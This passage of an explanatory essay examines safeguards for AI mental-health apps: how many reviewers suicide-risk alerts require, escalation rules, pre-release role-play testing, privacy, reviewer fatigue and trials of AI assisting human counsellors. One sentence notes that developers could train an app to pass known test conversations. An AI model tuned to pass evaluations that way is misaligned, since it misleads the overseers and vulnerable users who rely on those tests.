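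A company can make its software more sensitive, but it would have to pay people to review the extra alerts. If a new setting caught 99% of the acute cases and wrongly flagged 5% of the other conversations, the service would miss 20 acute cases a week instead of 100, but it would need 108 reviewers instead of 25. That is about one more full-time reviewer for each additional person found per week. A company might reasonably decide that this is worth the cost, but it should make the choice openly, because keeping the default setting also determines how many people the service will miss.

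Five minutes is enough time to read an alert, but not to help the person it flags. If each of the 1,900 people correctly flagged then spent 25 minutes making a safety plan with a member of staff, the service would need 20 more staff. Calling each person for ten minutes every day for the following week would take another 55. A response like the one in Thailand would therefore need about 100 staff per million conversations, which is four times as many as reading the alerts alone but about a twentieth of the number needed to read every conversation.

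These totals assume a steady flow of work. In the original example, an alert arrives every 51 seconds on average, day and night. A service that promised to review each alert within an hour would need extra staff for the busiest times.

### Turning a counsellor's safeguards into an app's

Lay programmes give their counsellors a narrow job, and an app's job can be narrow too if it offers a single treatment, screens people with a questionnaire and repeats the screening during the course. If a user starts describing voices that nobody else hears, the app should stop the activity schedule and arrange for a human to assess her. A determined user can get past the screening by retaking it and reporting milder symptoms, and there may be no health worker who has met her and would notice.

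Before release, testers could test the app with role plays like the ones in Zurich and keep the ENACT rule that one harmful reply outweighs any number of kind ones. They could run many more role plays with software than with a person. By the rule of three, 3,000 varied test conversations without a harmful reply would suggest that fewer than one in 1,000 similar conversations would include one. Some of the test conversations should last for hundreds of messages to catch faults that develop slowly.

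The developer would have to repeat these tests after any change to the model, its instructions or the detection software, and after introducing any rule that moves heavy users to a cheaper model. An independent tester should keep some test conversations secret so that developers can't train the app to pass them. The company could then release the new version to a small share of users first, much as trainees in Goa began with a few closely supervised patients.

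Reviewing a sample of sessions works better for software than for lay counsellors in one respect, because every user of an app gets the same system, while a recording of one counsellor reveals little about her colleagues. Two full-time reviewers could read 1,000 random conversations a week, which would give them a 95% chance of seeing any given fault that occurs in at least 0.3% of conversations.

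But random samples are a poor way to find missed suicide risk. In the original example, the 100 missed conversations are among 988,000 that raised no alert. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 conversations, a week's work for more than 60 people. Reviewers would do better to focus on users whose symptom scores are rising or who talk to the app for hours at a time.

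Reviewers also need an agreed standard. OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies to people in distress were desirable. One reviewer's approval is therefore weak evidence that a reply was good, so the service would need a second opinion on difficult cases.

Escalation should depend on a fixed rule. Chibanda, Verhey and colleagues (2016), in *Scaling up interventions for depression in sub-Saharan Africa*, set one out for the Friendship Bench's expansion to 60 clinics. Anyone who reports suicidal thoughts, or scores 11 or more out of 14 on the symptom questionnaire, goes immediately to a supervisor or to a team with a doctor, a nurse and a psychologist. Software could apply this rule even when a person might be too busy or embarrassed to do so. The Therabot researchers had staff call users in danger, whereas a service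 that only displays a phone number leaves users to seek help themselves.

A supervisor who loses confidence in a counsellor can take her off a case the same day. Someone at the company who is not responsible for sales needs similar power over the app. That person could close the app to new users, restore the previous version or limit it to people who also have a clinician. These intermediate steps matter because an executive whose only option is to shut down the whole service will probably hesitate to act.

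### Privacy, tired reviewers and nowhere to refer

A lay counsellor can tell a client who will hear the recording of their session, and the client can refuse. The people who review an app's conversations are strangers to its users. Some users will say less if they know that somebody may read what they write, but reviewing their conversations without their knowledge breaks their trust.

Anonymity may help people to speak openly, but it limits how a service can respond. Supportiv doesn't collect names, so its moderators can show a suicidal user a page of links but can't visit or phone. A service that promised daily checks would need each user's phone number, and perhaps a relative's. Contacting a relative carries risks, especially if the user is afraid of that relative. Trusted Contact reduces these risks by letting users choose who is alerted and by leaving the conversation out of the alert.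 *Integrating safety planning, problem-solving therapy and peer support for suicide prevention* describes a programme for adolescents with HIV in Malawi that left the word "suicide" off its written safety plans in case someone else found them.

The work would be hard on reviewers. At five minutes an alert, a reviewer in the original example would read 96 alerts in an eight-hour day, about 15 of them from people in real danger. A lay counsellor who hears about a client's suicidal thoughts in week three may see that client recover by week six, but a reviewer would see only the worst moments. Reviewers may also read an alert less carefully after dismissing ten false alarms. Shorter shifts would help, and managers could measure lapses by adding test alerts to the queue. Both measures would raise the number of staff needed above 25.

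The most serious gap is that many users have no local service to go to. Nearly half the world's people live in countries with fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 people, according to *Between Help and Harm*. Lay programmes face the same shortage but can work around it because they work near their clients. In Thailand, counsellors and supervisors did the follow-up themselves. They visited clients at home when they couldn't reach them by phone, and asked community health workers to help those without family support. The programme in Malawi gave each client the name of a doctor or nurse, the counsellor's number and the location of the client's usual clinic.

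A company with users in a hundred countries can't send anyone to their homes. It could offer its app only where it has arranged for a local organisation to take referrals, as a lay programme would. But that would exclude many of the people who have no other care, and they are the strongest reason for offering AI support. A better compromise might be to serve them with follow-up calls from its own staff, and to tell them at the start that nobody can come in an emergency. That would still protect them less than a counsellor in the same village would.

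### AI as the helper's assistant

Some services avoid part of this problem by having a person conduct the conversation while AI assists. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*, tested such an assistant with 300 volunteers from TalkLife, a peer support site. Each volunteer wrote replies to ten real posts, and half of the volunteers could get AI suggestions for making their replies more empathic. For example, the system might suggest replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!"

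Other TalkLife users preferred the AI-assisted group's replies 47% of the time and the unassisted group's 37% of the time. The AI-assisted group also scored 20% higher on an automated measure of empathy, but the difference was only between 1.48 and 1.77 out of 6. Among volunteers who said they found such replies difficult to write, the score was 39% higher with AI. The people who wrote the posts never received the replies, and the researchers had removed all posts about suicide and self-harm. The trial is good evidence that AI can improve an untrained helper's wording, but it provides no evidence about safety in an emergency.

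AI can also train helpers before they see clients. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), more than 90 novice counsellors practised with simulated clients. Those who also received AI feedback got better at asking questions and reflecting back what the client had said. Those who only practised became about 10% less empathic. Letting lay counsellors rehearse with a chatbot without feedback could therefore do some harm.

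The effects of such training may last. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists* describes a trial by Tanana and colleagues with 151 people who were not therapists, some of whom received AI feedback. The share of their remarks that were reflections was 91% higher than in the comparison group, and still 76% higher after the feedback stopped. However, software scored the remarks, and the clients were simulated.

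*Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* reports on real conversations at the crisis line in India whose counsellors use an AI copilot. The counsellors substantially rewrote the copilot's draft in 29.5% of 94,209 messages, and rejected the other drafts or sent them almost unchanged. Their most common change when rewriting was to remove a question, and in a third of rewrites they removed an expression of empathy. Some counsellors thought the copilot moved to coping techniques before the client had had time to talk.

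Counsellors disagreed about whether the software helped in the most dangerous cases. In a survey of 56 counsellors, 20% said it was most useful in cases of suicide and self-harm, while 14% said it was least useful in those cases. Of those with more than three years' experience, 86% thought it helped keep clients safe, compared with 45% of those with less than six months. The study did not measure what happened to clients, so it can't show which group was right. Most of those surveyed had postgraduate degrees in psychology, and lay counsellors might be less willing to overrule the software.

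AI may also help supervisors and therapists between sessions. *Effects of an Artificial Intelligence Platform for Behavioral Interventions* reports a randomized trial of software that gives therapists feedback on their sessions and helps them write notes faster. Patients whose therapists used the software attended twice as many sessions as patients in ordinary treatment, and their symptoms improved three to four times as much. Those effects look too large, because feedback systems in general reduce symptoms by only about 0.15 standard deviations. In Kenya, Lilan and colleagues plan a randomized noninferiority trial of their tool for scoring lay providers' sessions. The trial will test whether AI-assisted supervision improves the providers' skills or their students' mental health.
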